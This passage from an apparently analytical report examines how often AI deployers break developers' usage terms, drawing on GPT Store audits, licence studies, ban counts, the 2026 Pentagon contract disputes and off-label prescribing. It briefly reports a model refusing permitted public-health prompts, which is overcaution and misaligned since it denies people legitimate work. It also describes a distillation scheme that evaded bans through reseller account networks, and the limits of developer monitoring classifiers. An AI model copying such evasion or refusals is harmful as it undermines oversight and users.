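The largest count is *GPTRACKER*, by Shen, Shen and colleagues. They searched the store every two weeks from March to October 2024, using 10,000 common English words, and collected 755,297 GPTs. A language model scored each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions for signs of forbidden uses such as fraud, malware and hate speech. Two of the researchers then read the 3,166 highest-scoring GPTs and counted one as misused only if both agreed. They counted 2,051 as misused, or 0.27% of all the GPTs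 collected.

The true rate must be higher, because this method catches only builders who advertise what they are doing. After a GPT named "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" disappeared from the store, its builder uploaded a new one named "Vortex GPT". A separate scan of web links found 446 GPTs that linked to malicious sites, including some sites that posed as trading platforms. Shen and colleagues also mention an earlier team that checked 1,000 GPTs by hand and found eight misused ones. That rate is about three times what Shen and colleagues found, though eight cases are too few for a reliable comparison.

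*Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) found a breach rate more than 180 times as high among medical GPTs. The researchers collected 6,233 of these GPTs in January 2026 and selected 1,500: the 1,000 most used, 250 from the middle of the usage ranking and 250 from the bottom. A language model again checked the names, descriptions and opening questions against OpenAI's policies, and classified 49.8% of the GPTs as in breach.

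Medical chatbots may well break the terms more often than average, but much of the gap comes from how the two studies handled OpenAI's rule on health advice. Shen and colleagues left health advice out of their count because OpenAI's guidance on it had become so unclear that they expected false positives. Ogundoyin and colleagues also found the guidance unclear, for example on whether a disclaimer makes medical advice acceptable, and wrote their own detailed criteria. Human reviewers agreed with the model's verdicts about nine times in ten, but that doesn't show that OpenAI would read its policy the same way.

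The sample also leans towards popular GPTs, which did worse. The rate was 54.3% in the top group, 48.0% in the middle and 33.6% at the bottom. If the GPTs outside the top 1,000 resemble the two smaller samples, the rate for all 6,233 is between 37% and 49%.

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, judged breaches by what the chatbots said in conversation, which neither of the other two teams did. They used search terms such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework" to find 782 GPTs, asked each one five direct questions that invited a breach, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. At least one answer broke the rules in 58.7% of the GPTs. The rate was 98.0% for romantic chatbots, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones.

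These failure rates come from test questions put to GPTs chosen because they looked likely to fail. A bigger problem with using them to judge deployers is that GPT-4 often broke the same rules without any customisation. Rodriguez and colleagues gave uncustomised GPT-4 the same questions they had put to 688 of the GPTs. Of those GPTs, 382 had broken the rules, and GPT-4 also broke them on 348 of those 382 question sets. One widely used GPT, which its builder advertised as a tool for searching and summarising documents, wrote a complete university essay on request, a use its builder may never have considered.

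OpenAI bans GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", so a builder who publishes a virtual girlfriend breaks the rule even if nobody uses it.

### Licence terms that get lost

The next user of a downloadable model won't know about its restrictions unless the licence comes with it. A group at Queen's University in Canada has measured how often it does.

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the licences of models on Hugging Face with those of projects that load them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 35.5% broke the model's licence under the study's rules. In most of these cases, the model's licence restricted how people could use the model, but the project had a permissive licence, which lets people do almost anything.

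The rate was 3.2% under the compatibility rules behind an EU licensing tool and 1.1% under an earlier research team's rules. Jewitt and colleagues argue that the older rules miss a common requirement in AI licences that applications include the model's original terms. That seems right, but many of these projects probably contain only code that downloads the model, not a copy of it, and their developers may have meant the permissive licence to cover just that code. Lawyers could disagree about whether that is a breach.

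In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) later traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application to check whether licences were passed on. Licences written for AI models, which often restrict use, survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application where both had a known licence. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has such a licence, and 314 of the 321 applications built on it that had a known licence had dropped StarCoder's. The sample covers popular models whose makers declare their training data, and only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face have such a declaration.

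Most of those 314 applications may be harmless programming aids that lost the label without being put to a forbidden use. But anyone who builds on one of them gets no notice that the restrictions exist, and so can comply with them only by chance.

Carelessness probably explains more of this non-compliance than any wish to do forbidden things. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) looked at permissive licences, which require little beyond keeping the licence text and copyright notice. Where a model came with both, only 5.75% of applications kept the notice, even though copying a text file takes almost no effort and would not have limited what they could do.

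None of this applies directly to models behind an API, where the customer accepts the terms but never receives a copy of the model. The 2025 paper leaves that case to future work.

### Banned accounts and the missing denominator

For models that developers host themselves, the most prominent figures are counts of banned accounts. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, according to its *Platform Security* (2025), and 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The January 2026 edition of the latter page gives 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and the July 2026 edition gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026.

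The almost eightfold rise in bans in half a year could reflect worse compliance, but it could equally come from more customers, better detection or a surge in fake accounts. Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its usage policy, but also for being opened from an unsupported country or by someone under 18, as Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported. The total therefore counts a teenager with a chatbot account the same as a software firm that deleted its approval queue. Some bans are also mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans.

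Even a clean count of deployers caught breaking one rule would not give a compliance rate. Suppose *N* deployers are subject to the rule, a share *b* of them break it, and the developer catches a share *d* of those. Then

number caught = *N* × *b* × *d*.

The compliance rate is 1 − *b*, which the developer can't calculate without knowing *d*. Suppose 10,000 companies run email agents under the approval rule, and the developer finds that ten of them have no approval queue.

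| Share of breaches the developer catches | Companies in breach | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2% | 500 | 95% |
| 0.2% | 5,000 | 50% |

The same ten cases fit all three rows. Anthropic's published figures are even harder to use because they also lack the total number of accounts, *N*.

The GPT Store gives a hint about *d*. In September 2024 Shen and colleagues sent OpenAI a list of 1,804 misused GPTs, and within two weeks 1,316 of them were gone. OpenAI presumably agreed that most of the list broke its rules. Yet these GPTs had been in its store, with their purpose stated in the name or description, until outsiders reported them. If a platform misses that many breaches that anyone can read, a developer probably does not catch most of the hidden ones.

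Rodriguez and colleagues had less success. OpenAI directed them to a public form for reporting GPTs one at a time, and two weeks later seven of the GPTs they had reported were gone. The model fees for their entire audit came to $10.06, so cost can't be the main obstacle to finding breaches like these.

#### One actor with thousands of accounts

Ban counts are also a poor measure of how many deployers break the terms, because one deployer can have many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them for MiniMax. Distillation is a normal technique, but Anthropic's terms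 forbid using Claude for it in this way, and the company doesn't sell Claude in China.

The companies bought access through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each account Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. If Anthropic banned all of those accounts, a single operator would add more than 20,000 to the total number of banned accounts.

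Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and signs in the infrastructure they used. In some cases, other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic competes with all three companies and used the announcement to argue for export controls on chips, so it had reasons to present the case as strongly as possible. None of the three had responded when TechInformed reported the story. According to Just Security, OpenAI similarly told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

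The average account made fewer than 700 exchanges, which would hardly stand out for a business customer. Near-identical prompts, sent tens of thousands of times across the accounts, revealed the scheme. A threat report like this one covers only the schemes that a developer caught, and doesn't show how many went undetected.

### Rules that leave no trace

A provider can see a customer copying its model through the API because the copying is done through API requests, and a virtual girlfriend app is visible in the store because its builder wants people to find it. The rules that keep out triggering conditions are mostly about supervision, permissions and access to data, and a deployer can break those without changing anything an outsider sees. For example, the dental practice's agent writes the same replies whether or not the receptionist reads them.

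Data access is a partial exception. When a GPT connects to an outside service through what OpenAI calls an Action, the store's data includes a full technical description of the connection, so researchers can see what information it requests. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) covered 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions. Several of the Actions collected passwords, which OpenAI explicitly prohibits, and only 5.8% clearly disclosed the data they collected. Ogundoyin and colleagues found 170 medical GPTs with Actions, and could open a privacy policy for only 73 of them. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) examined 44,102 parameters that 5,286 GPTs use in calls to outside services. Rodriguez and colleagues cite it as showing that the services collect extensive personal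 data, often without proper disclosure.

Those results are about as close as the store audits get to the rules that matter for an email agent, but they are still not very close. An auditor can see from a public Action what a service requests from the chatbot's users, but not which mailboxes a company has opened to an agent on its own network.

Research on agents' permissions doesn't focus on whether deployers keep to the terms. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 papers and systems and compared five commercial agents. It found that the commercial products tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users can't always control the guardrails. This finding covers the options available to deployers, not the settings they use. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that earlier work gives limited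 insight into how developers respond when an agent asks for permission during a task.

Anthropic's figures on Claude Code cover real settings, but no rule required those users to keep the prompts on. Anthropic also can't observe an email agent that a customer wrote in the same way.

A breach rate from the store audits can't simply be applied to the approval rule, because deployers have different reasons to break or keep each rule. Very few people want to build a chatbot for fraud, so a low breach rate for that rule is unsurprising. Almost every company with an email agent would save time by dropping the approval queue. But a company also has its own reasons to want someone checking its mail, while the builder of a virtual girlfriend gains nothing from the rule against such bots. The breach rate for the approval rule could plausibly be far above 0.27% or far below 49.8%.

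### Which deployers the evidence covers

Most of the evidence is about **hobbyists and small developers**, and the studies rarely make it possible to tell the two apart. In the count by Shen and colleagues, 92% of those who built a misused GPT had built only one, but one builder published 97 in four hours, all meant to help AI-written text get past detectors. Of the 6,233 medical GPTs, 3,346 came from developers who had published just one. The GitHub projects in the licence studies range from weekend experiments to serious products. Studies have measured how often this whole group complies with content rules and licence texts, and there are some findings about data collection.

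**Hostile actors**, who appear in developers' threat reports, open accounts in order to break the rules, so there is little point in estimating their compliance rate. A developer should assume that they will ignore any promise, and work on keeping them out. They may not matter much for the approval rule, though, since a company that wants to copy Claude has no special reason to let an agent send unsupervised email.

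These studies reveal least about **large firms with legal departments**. The closest figure comes from *Permissive-Washing*, which found that only 1.5% of the permissively licensed models and datasets from major organisations on Hugging Face included both the licence text and a copyright notice. Large organisations can therefore be careless with licence paperwork too. But they were publishing their own work, which is quite unlike keeping to the terms of a supplier that can cut off their access.

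Deployers differ greatly in reach. About 86% of the medical GPTs had 100 conversations or fewer, while 15 of them had at least 100,000 each. A compliance rate that counts every deployment equally therefore mostly reflects chatbots that hardly anyone uses. If an insurer that runs one email agent for millions of customers switched off its approval queue, the rate would barely change, but the insurer could expose more people to unsupervised email than all the hobbyists combined.

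## What did the Pentagon contracts of 2026 show?

Court records describe the Pentagon, a very large deployer, in more detail than any audit describes an ordinary company. In early 2026 the Pentagon negotiated with two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, that wanted almost the same limits on military use. Anthropic could enforce its limits only by contract, while OpenAI said it could also use technology to enforce its own. The two deals therefore allow a rough comparison of contractual and technical enforcement with the same customer.

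### Anthropic's two limits

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to an August 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. OpenAI, Google and xAI also agreed in 2025 to develop military prototypes, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

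The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive explained the reasons for both limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The US government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei also said today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. The weapons limit therefore resembles the approval rule for the email agent, in that the developer thinks its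 model is unsafe in a particular setting and relies on the customer not to use it there.

Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon kept to limits on how it used Claude. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with a federal appeals court in April, the company said it can neither see how anyone uses Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks nor disable it there. Anthropic can influence the model only before delivery, mainly through training.

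Training is thus the only technical limit of Anthropic's that stays with the model on an isolated network, and the military version may have had less of it. Anthropic told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution" as its ordinary ones, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. (The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.)

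A developer in this position can still ask the deployer about its compliance, which is one of the few ways to check a contractual limit, but doing so proved risky. During a military operation, an Anthropic executive made a comment to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers about the use of Claude. The court could not tell from the record whether the comment concerned the law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the job, and Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Even so, the Pentagon treated the comment as a sign of hostility and cited it when it labelled Anthropic a security risk.

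None of this shows that the Pentagon broke either limit. It spent months trying to remove terms that it could probably have ignored without Anthropic noticing, which suggests that the terms constrained it somewhat even without detection. Its lawyers and contractors may have taken the terms seriously. Or the Pentagon may simply have objected in principle to a supplier setting such terms.

### From one supplier to the other

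The dispute began in September 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two limits. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" term.

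Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

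OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that same day. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI described the terms and argued that its limits were "more enforceable" than Anthropic's for several reasons. The model would run only in the cloud, so the Pentagon would get no copies to install on equipment in the field. OpenAI would run and update its own "safety stack", which includes classifiers that look for forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would be "in the loop". The contract itself would also state limits.

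OpenAI's contract allows use "for all lawful purposes", with exceptions. The system will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The first version also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On March 2, after further talks, OpenAI announced an additional clause saying the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. This ban includes deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sellers.

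| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement, as OpenAI describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | The Pentagon's secure networks | The cloud only |
| Filters | They record risk scores that Anthropic cannot read, and they cannot intervene | OpenAI runs and updates them |
| The developer's staff | They reach a deployed model only if the Pentagon lets them | "In the loop", with no description of their powers |
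| Limit on surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where it is legal | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Limit on weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires a human |

### Are OpenAI's limits more enforceable?

Cloud-only deployment enforces one limit without any promise from the customer. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in a data centre, so unless OpenAI hands over a copy of its model, the Pentagon cannot use it to control a weapon that has to work without a connection.

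OpenAI also says that fully autonomous weapons would require a model on the device. That is probably right for many weapons, since an enemy can jam a radio link. But a model in a data centre could choose targets from live video and send the coordinates to a connected weapon. In that case, the limit depends on whether a person makes the decision to fire.

OpenAI may have no way to tell whether a person reviews the model's output before it reaches a weapon. Suppose military software sends the model a request to rank twelve vehicles by how likely each is to carry a missile launcher. The request and the answer are the same whether an officer studies the ranking or another program passes the top entry straight to a weapon. The developer of the email agent's model had the same problem, because it could see the request to send a message but not whether anyone had approved it.

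Keeping a model in the cloud does even less to prevent surveillance, because large collections of records are normally searched in a data centre anyway. A classifier could catch a request to list everyone who attended a protest in Ohio. But if an analyst asks which of 5,000 phones visited the same address twice in one week, the request might not reveal whether the phones belong to Americans, whether the data came from a court order or a commercial seller, or whether the analyst is looking for a foreign spy.

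OpenAI has a better chance of noticing large-scale surveillance. Tracking a whole population would probably take many similar requests, and a developer that can monitor the traffic might spot the pattern. Anthropic could not have done this on the Pentagon's networks.

OpenAI's cleared staff could also ask what a job is for, which a classifier cannot do. But OpenAI did not say in its announcement what these employees can see, or whether they can stop a use they object to. Anthropic says its own cleared engineers work on deployed models only with the Pentagon's permission and oversight. If OpenAI's staff work under similar conditions, the Pentagon controls much of what they can find out.

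OpenAI's limit on who can use the model may be the easiest of its limits to check. The Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. A developer that controls the accounts can refuse to open one for an agency, but it might not notice if another part of the Pentagon ran requests on that agency's behalf.

#### What depends on the wording

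OpenAI describes its weapons principle as a flat ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract clause is narrower, because it applies only where some rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon writes some of those rules. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text partly supports this. It gives the date of one Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, January 25, 2023, but the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, so the two sides could easily disagree about what that phrase means.

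The March addition on surveillance is an improvement because it covers the purchased data that Amodei had complained about, but the word "intentionally" weakens it. During the negotiations, Anthropic had warned that using Claude for surveillance might collect more information about Americans "than the user intended". If an agent caused this harm by searching too widely by mistake, the Pentagon could argue that it had not broken the clause.

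If the Pentagon does break the terms, OpenAI says it could terminate the contract. It mentions no lesser sanction.

Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to staff. That seems too harsh if OpenAI runs the filters it describes, since Anthropic's own filter on Claude Gov could not block anything. Both companies had reasons to criticize the other's deal, and the details of OpenAI's system come from OpenAI, which published them to defend the agreement. According to OpenAI's description, it can enforce a ban on weapons that carry the model on board and has some chance of detecting mass surveillance. It depends on the Pentagon's good faith for everything else, as Anthropic did.

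### The "minimal refusal rates" document

A model's refusals are another obstacle to forbidden uses, and the Pentagon wanted fewer of them. In September 2026 The Intercept, a news site, published contract documents it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Biddle reported that in one of them, labelled "P00003", the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Another, which OpenAI and the government both signed on February 6, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to a version of P00003 that day.

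OpenAI denies ever agreeing to such language. It says the document was an early Pentagon draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft, and its spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any current contract with OpenAI, according to 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026), a Chinese report.

There are reasons to doubt these denials. The Intercept asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. The spokesman also did not rule out that an earlier contract contained the phrase. But government offices sometimes release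 the wrong file, and even if OpenAI signed this version on February 6, the agreement it announced three weeks later may have replaced it.

Both sides' accounts imply that the Pentagon proposed the phrase, but it may have wanted only to prevent refusals of permitted work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Anthropic also trained Claude Gov to handle classified material that standard Claude might refuse. A military customer has good reason to want OpenAI's models adjusted in the same way.

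A low refusal rate is a target for the whole model, so training that removes mistaken refusals may also remove some that the developer relies on. If OpenAI had accepted the phrase, the Pentagon could have complained of a breach whenever the model refused too often, which would have weakened OpenAI's claim to "full discretion" over its safety stack. A customer can therefore use a contract to loosen technical limits, even when the developer's own software enforces them.

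### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the supply chain label in two courts because Hegseth had imposed it under two laws. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

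The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25 under the other law. It held by two votes to one that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

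This concern does not fit Anthropic's two contract terms well. A model's training can make it refuse a request, and a filter run by the developer can block one, but a contract clause cannot shut down a model on a network Anthropic cannot access. By that reasoning, OpenAI's safety stack threatens a military operation more than Anthropic's contract did, yet the Pentagon accepted it. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon, so the deeper objection was probably to a supplier deciding which lawful uses were acceptable.

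On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

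Neither case tested whether a developer can make the Pentagon obey a usage policy, because Anthropic did not ask for that. Anthropic accepted throughout that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Judge Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to do so.

### A customer with more power than its supplier

The Pentagon has since replaced Claude. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to a Korean news report (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). The original target was the end of August, but the move took longer because Claude was built into many systems.

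Losing Claude was therefore a serious setback for the Pentagon, but it chose that over accepting the two limits. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, and the Pentagon now uses several companies' models, so losing one supplier will hurt it less. That weakens OpenAI's only stated remedy, which is termination.

Even when it wanted to stop supplying a model, the supplier did not fully control when it could do so. Under Hegseth's order, Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and he had earlier threatened to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei had already offered to keep the models available during a handover. But a developer that discovered a serious breach might want to withdraw its model that day, and if the model ran on an isolated network, the developer would also need the customer to switch off the copy.

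Anthropic says the label cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Other developers will have noticed, and one that finds evidence of a breach by a customer this powerful may say nothing, in which case even perfect detection would not lead to a sanction.

Most deployers lack the Pentagon's power over developers. A dental practice cannot write its own version of the usage policy, run the model on a classified network or bar its supplier from working with other companies. If it deletes the approval queue and the developer finds out, the developer can cut off its access the same day. Large banks and hospital groups fall in between, since they can bargain over terms and switch suppliers but cannot punish a supplier for refusing.

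The Pentagon was also unusual in how openly it objected. It read the terms, told Anthropic which ones it would not accept, and argued about them for months, so Anthropic knew its limits were at risk. A small company that finds the approval queue annoying will probably switch it off without raising an objection first.

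## What does off-label prescribing show about relying on instructions?

US doctors are free to depart from drug labels, and researchers have measured for more than twenty years how often they do and who gets hurt. No similar record exists for companies that deploy AI, so medicine is an obvious source of evidence on how people respond to safety instructions.

The argument that a drug is safe is much like the argument for the email agent. A manufacturer tests the drug on certain patients, at certain doses, for a certain illness. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then approves the drug for that use, with a label describing it. The trials give little evidence about other patients or other illnesses. *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making* explains, however, that once the drug is on sale, a doctor may legally prescribe it to any patient for any illness. The drug's safety in practice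 therefore depends on how doctors prescribe it as well as on the trials.

| In medicine | In AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Model | A model can do thousands of unrelated jobs |
| Label | Usage policy and operator terms | A regulator approves the label, but the developer writes its own policy |
| Manufacturer | Developer | The manufacturer may not promote unapproved uses |
| Prescriber | Deployer | The prescriber has a licence and usually sees each patient |
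| Patient | User, or whoever receives the agent's email | The patient normally knows about the drug |

Drug labels list approved uses and contraindications, and some also require precautions, such as regular blood tests. Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, distinguish off-label use, which lacks the evidence of benefit that approval requires, from contraindicated use, where there is evidence that the risk outweighs any benefit.

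The approval rule for the email agent is most like a blood test required for patients taking a certain drug. The dental practice may use the model for email, just as the patient may take the drug, but in both cases someone has to keep doing a tedious check that almost never finds a problem. Studies of contraindications and required tests are therefore more useful here than figures on off-label use in general.

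### How common and how harmful is off-label use?

The standard US estimate comes from *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006). The paper used a 2001 national survey that recorded the diagnosis for which a doctor used each drug, and compared the use of 160 common drugs with their approved uses. About 21% of use was off-label. For gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, the share was 83%. Of all the off-label use, 73% had little or no scientific support.

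Other estimates of the off-label share range from about 12% in Quebec to 38% in a 2008 US survey. In the newest large study, Blankart and Lichtenberg examined 1.6 million US prescriptions from 2016 to 2021 and classified 25% as off-label. They counted a prescription as on-label if the patient had any condition for which the FDA had approved the drug. When they considered only the condition that the patient's survey answers linked to that prescription, the off-label share rose above 40%. As in the audits of OpenAI's store, the measured rate depends on what counts as a departure.

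The same study classified 54% of prescriptions as contraindicated, meaning that the patient had at least one condition that a drug database lists as a reason not to take the drug. The share of US prescriptions that are dangerous mistakes is probably lower, because many of the database's 34,138 pairs of drugs and conditions are likely cautions that a doctor can reasonably weigh against the benefits.

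Doctors often have good reasons to prescribe off-label. According to *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*, drug companies have historically left children and pregnant women out of trials, so these patients may have no approved treatment. Doctors also prescribe off-label when the approved drug has failed. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites estimates that 50% to 75% of cancer therapies are off-label, and that 62% of children's outpatient visits end in an off-label prescription. The trazodone paper cites a finding by Berger and colleagues that off-label use made up as much as 43% of prescriptions within six months of a drug's approval.

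Measuring the harm is harder, because doctors usually don't have to record why they prescribed a drug. The Hospitalist's *An arena of the unknown* gives this as one reason nobody had studied the question systematically in adults. The pharmacist sees only the prescription, much as the email agent's developer sees only the request to send.

Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, followed 46,021 adults in Quebec who received 151,305 new prescriptions. They used an electronic record system in which doctors gave a reason for every new prescription. The rate of adverse events was 19.7 per 10,000 person-months for off-label use, compared with 12.5 for approved use. (One patient taking one drug for ten months contributes ten person-months.) After adjusting for differences between patients and drugs, they estimated that the risk was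 44% higher with off-label use.

The extra risk was almost entirely in off-label uses without strong scientific evidence, where the risk was 54% higher than for on-label uses. For off-label uses with strong evidence, it was an estimated 10% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. So the evidence behind a use seems to matter more than whether the use is on the label. *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a study of 230 children at an Italian hospital, found adverse reactions in 13.0% of off-label prescriptions and 13.4% of on-label ones. The sample was small, and doctors at a specialist hospital like this one may choose off-label treatments with unusual care.

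A deployer that departs from a developer's rule may likewise add no risk if it has tested the alternative. For example, it might replace the receptionist with an automatic check that catches more bad emails than she did. But in the Quebec data, 80.9% of doctors' off-label prescriptions lacked strong evidence, according to HMP Global Learning Network, and there's no obvious reason to expect companies that find an approval queue annoying to have better evidence for their departures.

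### When safety depended on warnings

Cisapride, a heartburn drug, went on sale in the US in 1993. It could cause life-threatening heart rhythm problems in patients who had certain illnesses or took certain other drugs, including the common antibiotic erythromycin. In June 1998 the FDA described these dangers in a boxed warning on the label, and the manufacturer sent a letter to health professionals.

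Smalley and colleagues compared prescriptions for cisapride, a heartburn drug, in the year before FDA regulatory action with those in the year after. AHRQ, a US government health research agency, summarised their results in *Inappropriate prescribing of a popular heartburn drug continues despite FDA regulatory action*. The share of cisapride users who had a reason not to take it fell from 26% to 24% in one managed-care organisation, from 30% to 28% in another, and from 60% to 58% in a state Medicaid program, which covers people on low incomes.

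*Drug Utilization of Cisapride and Contraindicated Drugs* (2000) reported a larger effect. Overlapping prescriptions for cisapride and a drug that should not be taken with it fell by 30% after the June 1998 warning. Both results can be right. A 30% fall is only about one patient in a hundred if four in a hundred had such prescriptions to begin with. Smalley and colleagues also counted patients with illnesses that made cisapride dangerous, and a pharmacy's computer can detect two conflicting prescriptions much more easily than a heart condition.

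By March 2000, the safety information on cisapride's label had changed five times, and there had been 341 reports of heart-rhythm problems in users, including 80 deaths, according to Pink Sheet. Such reports don't prove that the drug was the cause. The manufacturer, Janssen, decided in consultation with the FDA that, despite its efforts to warn doctors, the risk of leaving the drug on general prescription was unacceptable (Pharmaceutical Online, 2000). From July, patients could get cisapride only through a limited program, and only certified doctors could enrol them, according to the Cleveland Clinic.

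The diabetes drug troglitazone is a closer match for the approval queue, because its safety depended on doctors repeating a routine task. The drug could destroy the liver, so the FDA told doctors to test patients' livers before treatment and regularly during it, and strengthened this advice several times. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, reports that 15% of patients had a liver test before starting the drug in the period before the FDA asked for any monitoring, and 44.6% did after four rounds of FDA action.

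But the label also required testing to continue during treatment, and for most patients it didn't. In that last period, 33.4% of patients had a test after one month of treatment, and 13% after five months of continuous use. Fewer than 5% had every required test. Someone who checked only whether doctors followed the instructions at the start would have greatly overestimated how many still followed them five months later. A developer that inspects a deployer's approval queue only on launch day could make the same mistake.

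Even so, *Troglitazone (Rezulin) and hepatic injury* (2001) found that reports of severe liver disease fell from 16.0 per 100,000 person-years in the drug's first year on the market to 6.1 in the second and 3.6 in the third. The paper suggests that doctors may have chosen and managed patients better once the danger was widely known. It's also possible that the patients most at risk had already come to harm or stopped taking the drug. Either way, the compliance rate for the tests was a poor guide to the trend in harm. Similarly, a dental practice that ignores the approval rule might still heed the developer's warning and keep the agent away from sensitive mail.

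Despite that improvement, troglitazone left the US market after 36 months and 90 reported cases of liver failure, according to *Impact of regulatory labeling for troglitazone and rosiglitazone* (Cluxton, Li and colleagues, 2005).

### When regulators restricted the supply

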